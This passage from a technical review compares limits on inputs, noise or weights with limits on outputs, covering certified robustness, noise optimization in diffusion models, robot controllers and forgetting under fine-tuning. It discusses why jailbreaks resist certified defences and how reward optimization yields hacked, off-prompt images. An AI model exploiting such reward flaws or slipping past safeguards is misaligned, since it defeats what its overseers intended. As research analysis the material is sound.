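Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each value, and $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx 1.28$, because 90% of the area under the curve lies to the left of 1.28. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is $0.25\times(1.28+1.28)\approx 0.64$.

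The formula holds for any classifier, however steep or irregular. It works because the noise turns a single image into a distribution of images. Moving the image by a distance $d$ shifts that distribution, and the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is $d^2/2\sigma^2$. By the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence between the old and new label probabilities can't be larger than this. That argument alone would certify a radius of about 0.51 in the example.

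Cohen and colleagues get the larger radius by finding the worst case among all classifiers that label 90% of the noisy copies A. As the input changes, this share falls fastest if the classifier's boundary is flat and at right angles to the change. Even then, the classifier still labels 75% of the copies A after a change of length 0.3, and the share falls to 50% at 0.64. They prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the classifier.

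The certificate's radius of 0.64 is too small to cover the earlier change of 1/255 to every value of a photo, because that change has a length of 1.52. It covers changes of 1/255 to at most about 26,700 of the photo's 150,528 values.

Smoothing also makes the classifier less accurate, because it has to classify images with heavy noise added. On ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 categories, accuracy on unaltered photos was 67% with $\sigma=0.25$, 57% with $\sigma=0.5$ and 44% with $\sigma=1$. A larger $\sigma$ allows larger radii but lowers this accuracy. The best certified accuracy, the share of photos labeled correctly with a guarantee at a given radius, was 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3.

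The guarantee is also slow to compute. Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies, which took 110 seconds per photo. Each certificate still had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Labelling a photo without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the method gave no label for 12% of photos. With 10,000 copies, it gave no label for 1%.

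### How robust image classifiers are now

Researchers measure a classifier's robustness either by attacking it or by proving that no attack within the limit can work. When an attack fails, a stronger one might still succeed, so robustness measured this way may later be revised down. Later attacks can't lower a proven result, but proofs usually cover fewer images.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 robust classifiers on a public leaderboard, which tests them with a standard set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories, the best accuracy under these attacks was 75.3% when they could change each pixel by at most 8/255. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

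*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports results on the same photos for guarantees under a per-pixel limit. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) instead built networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so when there is a clear margin between the top scores, a small enough change to the image cannot change the predicted class. Their weight matrices preserve length exactly, which keeps the product of the layers' bounds from growing with depth. They scaled the design to 2 billion parameters.

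| Photos | Limit | Evidence | Accuracy without changes | Accuracy within the limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | Attacks | 93.6% | 75.3% | Bunzel |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | Proof | 54.8% | 40.4% | *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per pixel | Proof | 79.2% | 65.1% | *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* |
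| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel | Attacks | 78.8% | 62.1% | Bunzel |
| ImageNet | Length 36/255 | Proof | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Length 1 | Proof | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

The best ordinary classifiers in Bunzel's comparison reach 99.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet. Robust models score lower, partly because they use older designs. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, they were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the photos and the limit on input changes.

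Methods based on random noise still do better at larger distances, although their guarantees hold only with high probability. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a distance of 1.5. Some of the strongest methods combine smoothing with diffusion models. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that these beat its own method on ImageNet but took 9 to 12 times as long to run.

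Larger networks and more data are unlikely to close the gap on their own. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers of many sizes and extrapolated the trend. They estimated that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that matching human performance with existing methods would take about $10^{30}$ computing operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips.

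In a small study, people also scored only about 90% on the altered images. The attack had changed roughly a tenth of the images enough that the original label no longer fitted. So even 8/255 per pixel, a standard limit in this field, sometimes allows the meaning to change, and a classifier that scored 100% would be giving some images a label that no longer fits.

### Why text is harder

Distance is harder to define for language model prompts. Adding the word "not" can reverse a request, and a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning. Text also has no equivalent of changing a pixel by 1/255, since a word either changes or stays the same.

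Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a more basic difficulty. The right label for a photo depends on what it shows, so researchers who alter a photo of a cat have to limit the changes so that it still shows a cat. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, need no such limit, because a model shouldn't give harmful help whatever the prompt. A guarantee that covered only prompts close to an ordinary one would miss most of the prompts an attacker might try.

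Rando and colleagues see little hope of carrying certified defences over to language models, because such defences need a precise limit on the input and a precise definition of failure, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Testing is also less reliable than for image models. Gradients are much less useful for choosing words than for adjusting pixels, and when the paper appeared, people were still finding stronger attacks than automated searches did. A language model that withstands an automated search may still fail on a prompt the search didn't find.

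## Does limiting the starting noise keep generated images close?

Most image generators start from random noise, so people can steer a trained generator by choosing the noise instead of retraining the network. The noise has a known distribution and the mapping from noise to image stays fixed, so this is a fairly clean case for comparing limits on what an optimizer may change (the noise) with limits on what it produces (the image).

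### From noise to picture

To train a diffusion model, researchers mix increasing amounts of Gaussian noise into real pictures and train a network to estimate the noise in each mixture. To generate a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove a little at a time, often over about 50 steps. The network also receives a prompt at each step, and the prompt determines what the picture shows. Stable Diffusion v1.5, used in most of the image experiments below, works on a compressed picture of 16,384 numbers, which a separate network then expands into pixels.

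With a deterministic sampler, the prompt and the starting noise fully determine the image. A stochastic sampler adds a fresh noise vector after each step, so the image also depends on those vectors.

Noise optimization treats the noise as the control. It generates a picture $G(z)$ from random noise $z$, scores it with a reward $r$, works out how the score would respond to each entry of the noise, and moves the noise a small step $\ell$ uphill:

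$$z_{\text{new}}=z+\ell\,\nabla_z\, r(G(z)).$$

It then repeats this without changing the network's weights. In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied this method, which they call DNO. They use a 50-step stochastic sampler and optimize every noise vector, so the optimizer controls more than 800,000 numbers per image. A deterministic sampler amounts to one particular choice of the later noise vectors, so optimizing all of them can reach at least as high a reward. In their tests, the reward also rose faster.

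The method is slow but effective. One of their rewards was the Aesthetic Score, a model trained on people's ratings of pictures, on which ordinary Stable Diffusion pictures average 5.367. DNO reached 5.754 after a minute of optimization and 8.587 after a few minutes, while generating pictures for ten minutes and keeping the best one reached only 6.531. Tracing the gradient back through many steps can also make it vanish or explode, which is why *CARINOX* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) optimizes the noise of generators that need only one step.

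### What ordinary noise looks like

A control limit that keeps the noise vector short would exclude ordinary noise, which is never short in 16,384 dimensions. The squared length of this noise is the sum of 16,384 squared entries that average 1, so its length is close to $\sqrt{16{,}384}=128$. More than 99.99% of samples have a length between 125 and 131. The Gaussian density falls with distance from zero, and at zero it is about $e^{8192}$ times the density at a typical sample, but the region near zero is so small that samples don't land there.

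Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but tossing it 1,000 times almost always gives about 600 heads. The typical set consists of the sequences or vectors that turn up in practice.

A diffusion model learns from typical noise, and its estimates can be badly wrong for other inputs. When Tang and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the zero vector instead of noise, the generated image showed nothing recognizable.

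A penalty that holds the length near 128 would exclude the zero vector but still allow a vector whose entries all equal 1, which has a length of exactly 128 and looks nothing like noise. Tang and colleagues also generated a quarter of a noise vector and repeated it four times. The repetition hardly affects the length, but the picture was again poor.

### Testing whether noise is typical

If the reward model has a flaw, reward hacking can happen with pictures that look much like the generator's usual ones. Tang and colleagues focus on out-of-distribution reward hacking, where optimization produces pictures that the original generator would practically never make. In a small example, they trained a diffusion model to produce points on a ring with radius between 0.8 and 1.2, then rewarded points for being near (1.4, 1.4), which is outside the ring. After 1,000 gradient steps, every point had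 left the ring. In another example, they used the prompt "black duck" and rewarded the picture's average brightness, and the duck was white after 50 steps.

They trace the problem to noise that has drifted out of the typical set, and penalize such noise with a statistical test:

1. Cut the noise vector into $m$ pieces of $k$ numbers each. They use $k=2$, which gives 8,192 pairs for a vector of 16,384 numbers.
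2. Average the pieces and measure the length $M_1$ of the average, which should be close to zero.
3. Compute the matrix $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i z_iz_i^{\top}$, which records how large the numbers in each position are and how they vary together. Measure its distance $M_2$ from the identity matrix, which should also be close to zero.
4. Turn both measurements into upper bounds on the probability that ordinary noise would deviate this much:

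$$p_1=2e^{-mM_1^2/2k},\qquad p_2=2\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{m}{2}\big(\sqrt{1+M_2}-1-\sqrt{k/m}\big)^2\Big).$$

5. Shuffle the entries at random and repeat, since any one way of cutting up the vector could miss a pattern. They use 100 shuffles.

Both bounds stop at 1, and $p_2$ is 1 whenever the inner bracket is negative. The optimizer then maximizes

$$r(G(z))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p_1+\ln p_2\big],$$

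where the average runs over the shuffles and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. For the zero vector, the average of the pieces is exactly right, but $M_2=1$ and $p_2$ is about $10^{-282}$. For the vector of ones, $M_1=\sqrt 2$ and $p_1$ is below $10^{-1778}$.

Tang and colleagues tested the penalty using rewards that conflicted with the prompt, such as rewarding brightness for "black rabbit". The penalty slowed optimization slightly, but the pictures matched their prompts better throughout, as measured by CLIPScore, which uses a network trained on pictures and captions. The penalty mattered less for rewards learned from human ratings. But when they optimized one of these, the Aesthetic Score, the penalty stopped the scores from two other preference models from falling. The optimization didn't use those two models, so this is decent evidence that the pictures kept some real quality.

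*Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (2026) replaces the penalty with a hard constraint. At every iteration, it projects both the noise and its gradient onto a set of vectors that resemble white noise.

### Typical noise can still give unusual pictures

Tang and colleagues' two tests can both miss noise that isn't Gaussian. A vector of 16,384 entries, each randomly set to +1 or −1, passes both and has a length of exactly 128. None of its entries lie strictly between −1 and +1, whereas about two thirds of the entries in real Gaussian noise do.

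Neither a limit on how far each noise vector moves nor a perfect test of whether each vector is typical would bound the drift. Suppose one ordinary noise vector in a million gives a defective picture. Nearly all of the vectors that give defective pictures are still typical, so an optimizer can pick one every time and always pass the test. A KL limit on the noise distribution would prevent this if it were below $\ln 10^6\approx 13.8$ nats, because moving all the probability onto a one-in-a-million event requires a divergence of at least that much.

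For some purposes this doesn't matter. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) steers video world models, which predict what a robot's cameras would record after given actions. If a robot drops an open bag from high above a table, the contents may spill, but a few random videos can easily miss this. The method optimizes up to about a million noise values so that the video shows such an event. It penalizes noise that has an unusual length, correlations between entries, or spatial frequencies that are stronger or weaker than in white noise. This raised the share of serious outcomes that the method detected from 54% to 94%.

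For someone who wants to know whether an accident could happen, a video made from typical noise is reasonable evidence that the accident is possible under the model. That evidence would not be sufficient if the accident also had to stay as rare as it was before. Someone who steers an image generator for the public usually cares how often bad images appear, so testing individual noise vectors is not enough.

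### Limiting the pictures instead

Zhai and colleagues argue that limits on the noise are insufficient and that the limit should apply to the pictures. Their method, MIRA, starts from random noise $z_0$ and looks for noise $z$ that minimizes

$$-r(x_0)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_0|z)\,\|\,p(x_0|z_0)\big),$$

where $x_0$ is the finished picture and $\beta$ is the price of drift. Nobody can compute this KL for real pictures, so MIRA uses a substitute.

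They compared MIRA with DNO, with DNO's noise penalty switched on, on prompts for 45 animals:

| | Base model | Best of 50 | DNO | MIRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 5.367 | 6.111 | 9.044 | 5.646 |
| Darkness | 0.087 | 0.353 | 1.044 | 0.894 |
| Brightness | −0.123 | 0.105 | 0.945 | 0.805 |
| Fit to prompt (CLIPScore) | – | 24.07 | 22.96 | 25.96 |
| Drift from base pictures (CMMD) | – | – | 0.281 | 0.063 |
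| Minutes per picture | 0.04 | 1.64 | 5 | 5 |

Each of the first three rows comes from separate runs that optimized that row's reward. The CLIPScores come from runs that optimized the Aesthetic Score. CMMD measures the distance between two collections of pictures, here the optimized pictures and 900 from the base model.

DNO's high scores often came with bad pictures. When prompted for a fly, it produced a picture with a high Aesthetic Score but no fly. When it optimized darkness, it produced pictures that were almost completely black. In a study with 100 volunteers, people preferred MIRA's pictures to DNO's in 80.30% of comparisons on Stable Diffusion v1.5. On SDXL, a larger model, the figure was only 55.75%. The SDXL comparison also used a different reward and more complex prompts, so it's hard to say why the advantage shrank.

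### What the proof establishes

The proof by Zhai and colleagues that close noise vectors need not give close distributions of pictures uses a simplified sampler that works on a single number:

$$x_{t-1}=\theta x_t+\epsilon_t.$$

Each of the $T$ steps multiplies the number by $\theta>1$ and adds fresh noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Two starting values $z_1$ and $z_2$ then lead to two bell curves of equal width, and the KL between them is

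$$\frac{\theta^{2T}(\theta^2-1)}{2\sigma^2(\theta^{2T}-1)}\,(z_1-z_2)^2.$$

This is a fixed coefficient times the squared distance between the starting values, so in this sampler a limit on the noise does bound the KL. The coefficient doesn't grow with the number of steps, because each step stretches the noise added earlier as well as the gap between the two curves. With many steps, it approaches $(\theta^2-1)/2\sigma^2$. For $\theta=1.5$ and $\sigma=1$, it falls from 1.125 after one step to within 0.1% of 0.625 after ten.

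The bound can still be useless when $\sigma$ is small, because the coefficient rises from 0.625 at $\sigma=1$ to 62.5 at $\sigma=0.1$. If each of 16,384 numbers passes through its own copy of this sampler and an optimizer moves every starting value by 0.01, the KL is about 1 nat for $\sigma=1$ and about 102 nats for $\sigma=0.1$.

The proof shows that no single bound covers every sampler, because $\theta$ can be arbitrarily large. Any particular sampler of this kind does have a bound, so closeness in noise can still control the KL. Whether that bound is useful depends on how strongly the sampler stretches differences and how much fresh noise it adds.

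Without fresh noise ($\sigma=0$), two different starting values always give two different results, and the KL is infinite however close they are.

This is also a problem for MIRA. In their experiments, Zhai and colleagues optimize the noise at every step, as DNO does, so nothing in the sampler is random. The KL in MIRA's objective is then infinite if the image changes at all.

### What MIRA actually penalizes

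In practice, MIRA replaces the KL with a difference between two sums, $S_0-S$. Each sum runs over the steps of the sampler:

$$S=\sum_t\sigma_t^2\,\|s(x_t|z)\|^2,$$

where the score $s$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the partly finished picture $x_t$, and $\sigma_t$ is the amount of noise at that step. $S_0$ is the same sum with $z_0$ in place of $z$. Zhai and colleagues start from the KL between whole trajectories, which is at least as large as the KL between finished pictures by the data-processing inequality. Their derivation evaluates both sums on the same trajectories, namely those that start from the optimized noise.

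Their algorithm instead runs the sampler from $z_0$ once, before optimization begins, and stores $S_0$. Because $S_0$ is then a constant, it has no effect on the gradient. The penalty pushes $S$ up whatever the original picture looked like, even after $S$ has passed $S_0$. Unlike a KL divergence, this quantity can be negative. Zhai and colleagues report small negative values, which they attribute to having few samples.

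Keeping to shared trajectories wouldn't have produced a limit on pictures either. If only the starting noise differs, the sampler follows the same rule after its first step, so all later terms cancel in the exact trajectory KL. This leaves the squared distance between the two first denoising steps, divided by twice the variance of the noise added there. In the one-number sampler with $\theta=1.5$ and $\sigma=1$, the trajectory KL is 1.125 per unit of squared distance between the starting noises, while the exact KL between the outputs is 0.625 after many steps. The trajectory KL is a valid upper bound, but it is nearly a control limit because it depends only on the noise and one step of the sampler.

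The derivation approximates the score's size at each step by the size of the added noise divided by its variance, $\sigma_t^2$. With that approximation, $S$ is the total squared length of the added noise vectors, each measured in standard deviations. MIRA's penalty would then discourage the optimizer from shrinking the noise, much as a penalty on length does. If the score were taken directly from the network, $S$ would be a different quantity, but still not a distance from the original picture.

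This doesn't affect the CMMD result, which compares finished pictures and doesn't use the substitute. MIRA's pictures did stay closer to the base model's, but the experiments can't show that a KL limit on pictures was the reason.

### Better control or less optimization?

MIRA's low drift is impressive only if MIRA also raised the reward, because an optimizer that did nothing would have no drift, and its pictures would look as natural as the base model's.

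On the Aesthetic Score, MIRA achieved only about 8% of DNO's gain over the base model, less than the gain from picking the best of 50 pictures. Picking the best of 50 took a third of the time, and it also limits the output, because it can't make any kind of picture more than 50 times as likely as before. Zhai and colleagues also compared MIRA with other methods given equal running time, using GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o picked MIRA over the best of 50 on 24 of the 45 prompts, which is no better than chance. It picked MIRA over DAS, which steers a population of candidate pictures and resamples the promising ones, on 17 of the 45.

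The results for darkness and brightness are more favourable to MIRA. It kept 84% and 87% of DNO's gains, and GPT-4o preferred its pictures on 64% and 78% of the animal prompts. These figures are harder to attribute to weak optimization. But the animal may disappear only during the last part of the gain in darkness, in which case stopping DNO a little earlier might have worked as well. The instructions to GPT-4o also asked for soft, natural lighting and for pictures that weren't completely black or white, which counts against DNO's typical failures.

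Comparing MIRA and DNO at equal reward would settle more of this question. Zhai and colleagues varied $\beta$ and plotted MIRA's reward against its drift, but they didn't do the same for DNO with different penalties or stopping times. They note that stopping early gives lower rewards and a better fit to the prompt. DNO after one minute, with a reward of 5.754 in Tang and colleagues' experiments, would be a natural comparison for MIRA at 5.646.

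They also found that DNO's Aesthetic Score climbs as the sampler takes more steps, while MIRA's stays nearly flat, and they read the climb as a sign of reward hacking. Reward hacking may explain part of the climb, but each extra step also gives DNO another noise vector to adjust, and that alone could raise its reward.

Training the generator itself with reinforcement learning, rather than optimizing the noise, can also produce such pictures. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports unrealistic, artifact-heavy pictures with high scores across a wide range of rewards.

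### Steering robots through their noise

Some robot controllers are also diffusion models, or close relatives of them, that turn noise into a short sequence of movements. Simsir and Oguz (2026), in *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering*, improve such a controller without retraining it. A small network looks at the situation $s$ and the random noise $\epsilon$ and adds a shift $\Delta(s,\epsilon)$ to the noise. Reinforcement learning trains this network to raise the reward while the average squared shift stays below a target $\delta$:

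$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta(s,\epsilon)\|^2\le\delta.$$

The limit is a proxy for a KL limit on the noise, based on Eyring and colleagues' approximation that the KL is half the average squared shift. Most of the experiments use $\delta=0.35$, or about 0.175 nats per decision if the approximation holds. During training, the penalty on the shift automatically rises while the average is above the target and falls while it is below, so nobody has to guess the right penalty for each new reward.

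The comparison method, DSRL, trains a network to choose the noise directly. On a simulated running robot, a hard cap kept the noise vector's length below 100, but the chosen noise still grew and performance got worse. When Simsir and Oguz removed the self-adjusting limit from their own method in a task with a simulated hand, training became unstable, the success rate fell, and the movements became less varied.

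They also tested the full method on a real robot arm, after training the shift in simulation. The arm picked up and placed a cube in 33 of 40 attempts, up from 18, and hung a mug in 17 of 20, up from 11. Reward hacking is less of a danger here than with pictures, because the reward is close to what people want. The main risk is that the controller behaves erratically when it receives noise unlike any it trained on, and limiting the shift reduces that risk fairly directly.

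Limiting the starting noise is less reliable at preserving the controller's range of behaviour. In a simple navigation task with four equally good goals, the steered controller reached several of them with $\delta=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, but settled on one with $\delta=0.1$. If the original controller chose the goals equally often, always choosing the same one requires a KL of at least $\ln 4\approx 1.39$ nats over a whole run. A target of $\delta=0.1$ allows about 0.05 nats per decision, and these add up by the chain rule, so 28 decisions are enough to reach 1.39. The approximation may also have failed, since pushing many noise vectors towards the same behaviour can require a shift that varies quickly with the noise.

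Chen, Ruan and Kingston (2026), in *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization*, combine a weak limit on the noise with a check on the results. They penalize noise vectors of unusual length, predict the path each vector leads to, and penalize collisions on that path. The robot uses the candidate whose noise has moved least among those with no predicted collision.

In one simulated task, a robot pushes a T-shaped block around obstacles that were absent during training. Working from camera images, the robot hit an obstacle in 84% of runs without steering and in 78% when it chose the best of 32 candidates. Adjusting the planned movements directly cut the collision rate to 24% but interfered with the pushing. Optimizing the noise with 16 candidates led to no collisions and the highest score.

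With steering, a real arm still collided in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 8 of 10 without it. Chen and colleagues explain that the arm can collide even when its planned path is collision-free, because its actual path may differ from the plan. Their check covers the controller's output and a prediction of what follows, but not the physical arm's actual motion.

### Steering while the noise stays random

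A limit on the controls gives much more when steering leaves the sampler's randomness in place. Suppose a steering rule looks at the unfinished picture at each step and adds a push, and the sampler then adds its usual fresh noise. Measured in standard deviations of that noise, let the push at step $t$ be $u_t$. Shifting a Gaussian by $u_t$ produces a KL of $\frac12\|u_t\|^2$, and the chain rule adds up the steps. As the steps become very small, the sum becomes an integral:

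$$\mathrm{KL}(P^u\,\|\,P)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\int_0^1\|u_t\|^2\,dt.$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of the sampler's whole trajectories without steering, and $P^u$ is the distribution with steering. Control theorists call the right-hand side the control energy. *Adjoint Matching* (2024) and *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (2026) derive the formula from Girsanov's theorem, which relates two random processes that have the same noise but different average motion. *One for All, All for One* (2026) covers steering that also changes the starting noise, which adds the KL between the two starting distributions.

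This is an equality, so limiting the average energy limits how far whole trajectories drift. By the data-processing inequality, the finished images can't drift further than the trajectories do.

The pushes have to be small in total length, though, not just in each entry. Over 50 steps, a push of total length 0.1 at each step gives a KL of 0.25 nats, while moving each of the 16,384 entries by 0.1 at every step gives 4,096 nats.

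The formula requires each push to depend only on what has happened so far, so it doesn't cover DNO, which chooses the noise itself after working out which picture it will lead to. The formula explains why the bound in Zhai and colleagues' example gets worse as the fresh noise shrinks. When $\sigma$ is a tenth as large, a push of the same size is ten times as many standard deviations, so it uses 100 times the energy. With no noise, the energy is infinite.

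At the best trade-off between reward and trajectory KL, the trajectory KL equals the KL on finished pictures. Elsewhere, limiting trajectories can be stricter than limiting pictures, since two samplers can produce the same pictures by different routes. *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* shows that the optimum multiplies each trajectory's probability by a factor that depends only on the finished picture's reward. Different routes to the same picture therefore keep their relative probabilities, which makes the two KLs equal. Steering that leaves the starting noise alone can generally reach this optimum only if the fresh noise has erased the starting noise's influence on the final picture.

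Howard and Nüsken (2026) explain in *A Mean-Field Framework for Inference-Time Distributional Control of Diffusion Models* that simply adding the reward's gradient to the sampler doesn't in general produce the intended distribution. Correcting the error requires generating many pictures in parallel and reweighting them during sampling.

Generators that work in one or a few steps often have no such random process to steer, so Eyring and colleagues limit the distribution of the starting noise instead. The optimal noise distribution multiplies the probability of each noise vector by a factor that depends only on the reward of its image. This also produces the same distribution of images as the optimum under a KL penalty on the images themselves.

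## Do small changes inside a model keep its behaviour close?

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new and usually narrower data. Unlike steering through the starting noise, it changes the network itself, so it can alter answers to prompts that have nothing to do with the new data. For example, a language model that learns chemistry may get worse at programming. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. One precaution is to limit how far training can move the weights or activations. Guaranteed bounds on the effect of a weight change are much too loose for networks of a useful size, so the evidence on whether such limits work comes mostly from experiments.

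### What predicts forgetting?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards for its own answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model separately on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. When both methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting, even without a KL penalty.

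To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues needed to compare thousands of training runs. This would have taken too much compute with language models, so they built a small test called ParityMNIST. A three-layer network first learned two tasks from 500 pictures each. For a picture of clothing, it had to name the item. For a handwritten digit, it could give any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct answers to a picture of a 4. An extra input told the network which task it was doing. The researchers then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at naming clothing.

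The digit task accepts any digit of the right parity, so a network can solve it perfectly in very different ways. Suppose the original network answers a picture of a 4 with each even digit 18% of the time and each odd digit 2% of the time. The closest perfect solution gives each even digit 20% of the time, at a $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ of 0.11 nats from the original. Always answering 0 is also perfect, but its KL is 1.71 nats. One set of supervised runs used the label 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, while reinforcement learning rewarded any digit of the right parity.

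For each of five training methods, they collected about 500 runs and checkpoints. They used several measures of how far each network had moved, recorded how much it had forgotten, and fitted a quadratic curve relating forgetting to each measure. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for. As before, $Q$ is the base model and $P$ is the new one.

| What moved | Measure | $R^2$ |
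|---|---|---|
| Outputs | $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ | 0.96 |
| Outputs | $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ | 0.93 |
| Outputs | Total variation | 0.80 |
| Outputs | Euclidean distance between probabilities | 0.56 |
| Weights | Spectral norm of the change | 0.58 |
| Weights | Length, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weights | Sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Activations | Euclidean distance | 0.55 |
| Activations | Sum of absolute changes | 0.52 |

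Some networks forgot a lot after small weight changes, and others had large weight changes without forgetting. KL predicted forgetting far better than any measure of weights or activations. But Euclidean distance between output probabilities did no better than two of the weight measures, so measuring outputs isn't enough by itself. One likely reason is that Euclidean distance barely changes as an answer's probability falls from 1% to 0.001%, whereas $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ keeps rising.

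Counting the changed weights doesn't help either. Other researchers had reported that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to bfloat16, a number format too coarse to record very small updates. When they used a finer format, the models performed the same, but the changes were no longer limited to a small share of the weights.

Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on digits, the new task, but forgetting on clothing. Measuring KL on the new task is convenient because nobody can list everything a large model already does, but it means the result is a correlation and not a bound. The extra input would let a network change all its clothing answers while leaving its digit answers exactly as they were. Ordinary training evidently doesn't do this, but an optimizer could if its objective rewarded it. On language models, the same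 kind of curve had an $R^2$ of 0.71. They attribute the weaker fit to noisy estimates, and they cannot yet explain why drift on the new task disturbs old skills.

An intervention also supported the idea. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct labels closest to the network's own probabilities caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than the curves, though training on such labels probably also changes the weights and activations less.

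### Why reinforcement learning drifts less

Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, so it rarely teaches answers the model would almost never give, whereas supervised training can use answers from any source. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation by training a model on science questions with four methods. The two methods that used the model's own current answers caused less drift and forgetting than the two that used answers from elsewhere. Whether a method also learned from wrong answers made little difference.

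Under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward provably ends at the perfectly accurate policy $P$ with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ from the base model $Q$. That policy drops the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions. The proof assumes that training solves each step of the problem almost exactly, but ordinary training takes only a small gradient step.

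Reinforcement learning can stay fairly close to the base model without finding the closest solution. For example, suppose a model gives two correct answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and a wrong answer with probability 0.6. The closest model that is always correct keeps the two correct answers in a ratio of 3 to 1. But if training follows the exact gradient and each answer has its own logit (the score that a network turns into a probability), the more common correct answer grows faster, and the ratio reaches 24 to 1 by the time accuracy is 99%. The KL divergence from the base model is then 1.02 nats. The minimum for 99% accuracy is 0.86, and a model with the same accuracy whose correct answers were all the rarer one would be at 2.23.

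### Results on larger models

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters and also found that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning. When Llama 3.1 8B learned Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle about reaching a target number, supervised fine-tuning gained 25.5 percentage points on the puzzle and lost an average of 36.4 on other tasks, while reinforcement learning gained 60.4 points and lost none on the other tasks.

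The reinforcement learning included a KL penalty, but removing it made little difference except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Training on the model's own recent answers was what limited forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting when the model wrote new training answers before each pass through the data, but it still caused severe forgetting when the model wrote them only once, at the start. In a simple simulation, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting once the new task was far from anything the model already did.

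Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between KL and forgetting than *RL's Razor* did. They measured $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ on the new task for two small models and three tasks, and its correlation with forgetting was 0.52. In all six combinations of model and task, reinforcement learning had both the smallest KL and the least forgetting. They also compared two versions of supervised fine-tuning, one trained on the model's own initial answers and the other on a larger model's answers. Here, though, the version with the larger KL caused less forgetting in four of the six combinations.

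Comparisons between tasks are even less reliable. Qwen 2.5 1.5B had a KL of 34.9 after reinforcement learning on Countdown and lost 0.9 points on other tasks. After supervised fine-tuning on its own answers to general-knowledge questions, its KL was only 3.0, but it lost 14 points. Differences in answer length may explain part of this, since KL adds up over tokens. Estimates from 100 examples are also noisy. Still, a developer couldn't choose a maximum KL on the new task and expect it to cap forgetting.

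### Weighting weight changes by their effect

A plain length treats all weights alike, although some affect the output far more than others. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, gives each weight its own price. It adds the penalty

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^0)^2$$

where $\theta_i^0$ is the old value of weight $i$ and $F_i$ is its Fisher information on the old task. For small steps, half the Fisher-weighted squared change approximates the KL, so Shenfeld and colleagues describe the method as approximate KL minimization. It ignores interactions between weights, since a full Fisher matrix for a large network would be too big to store.

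In the ParityMNIST experiment, the Fisher-weighted measure predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of only 0.58. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the Fisher information on the clothing task, where the forgetting happened, so the measure should have tracked the drift in the clothing answers closely if the approximation had held. The weights had probably moved too far for that.

The natural gradient uses the same approximation to choose each step. If $g$ is the gradient of the score, the step that raises the score most for a KL of about $\varepsilon$ is

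$$\delta=\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{g^{\top}F^{-1}g}}\;F^{-1}g.$$

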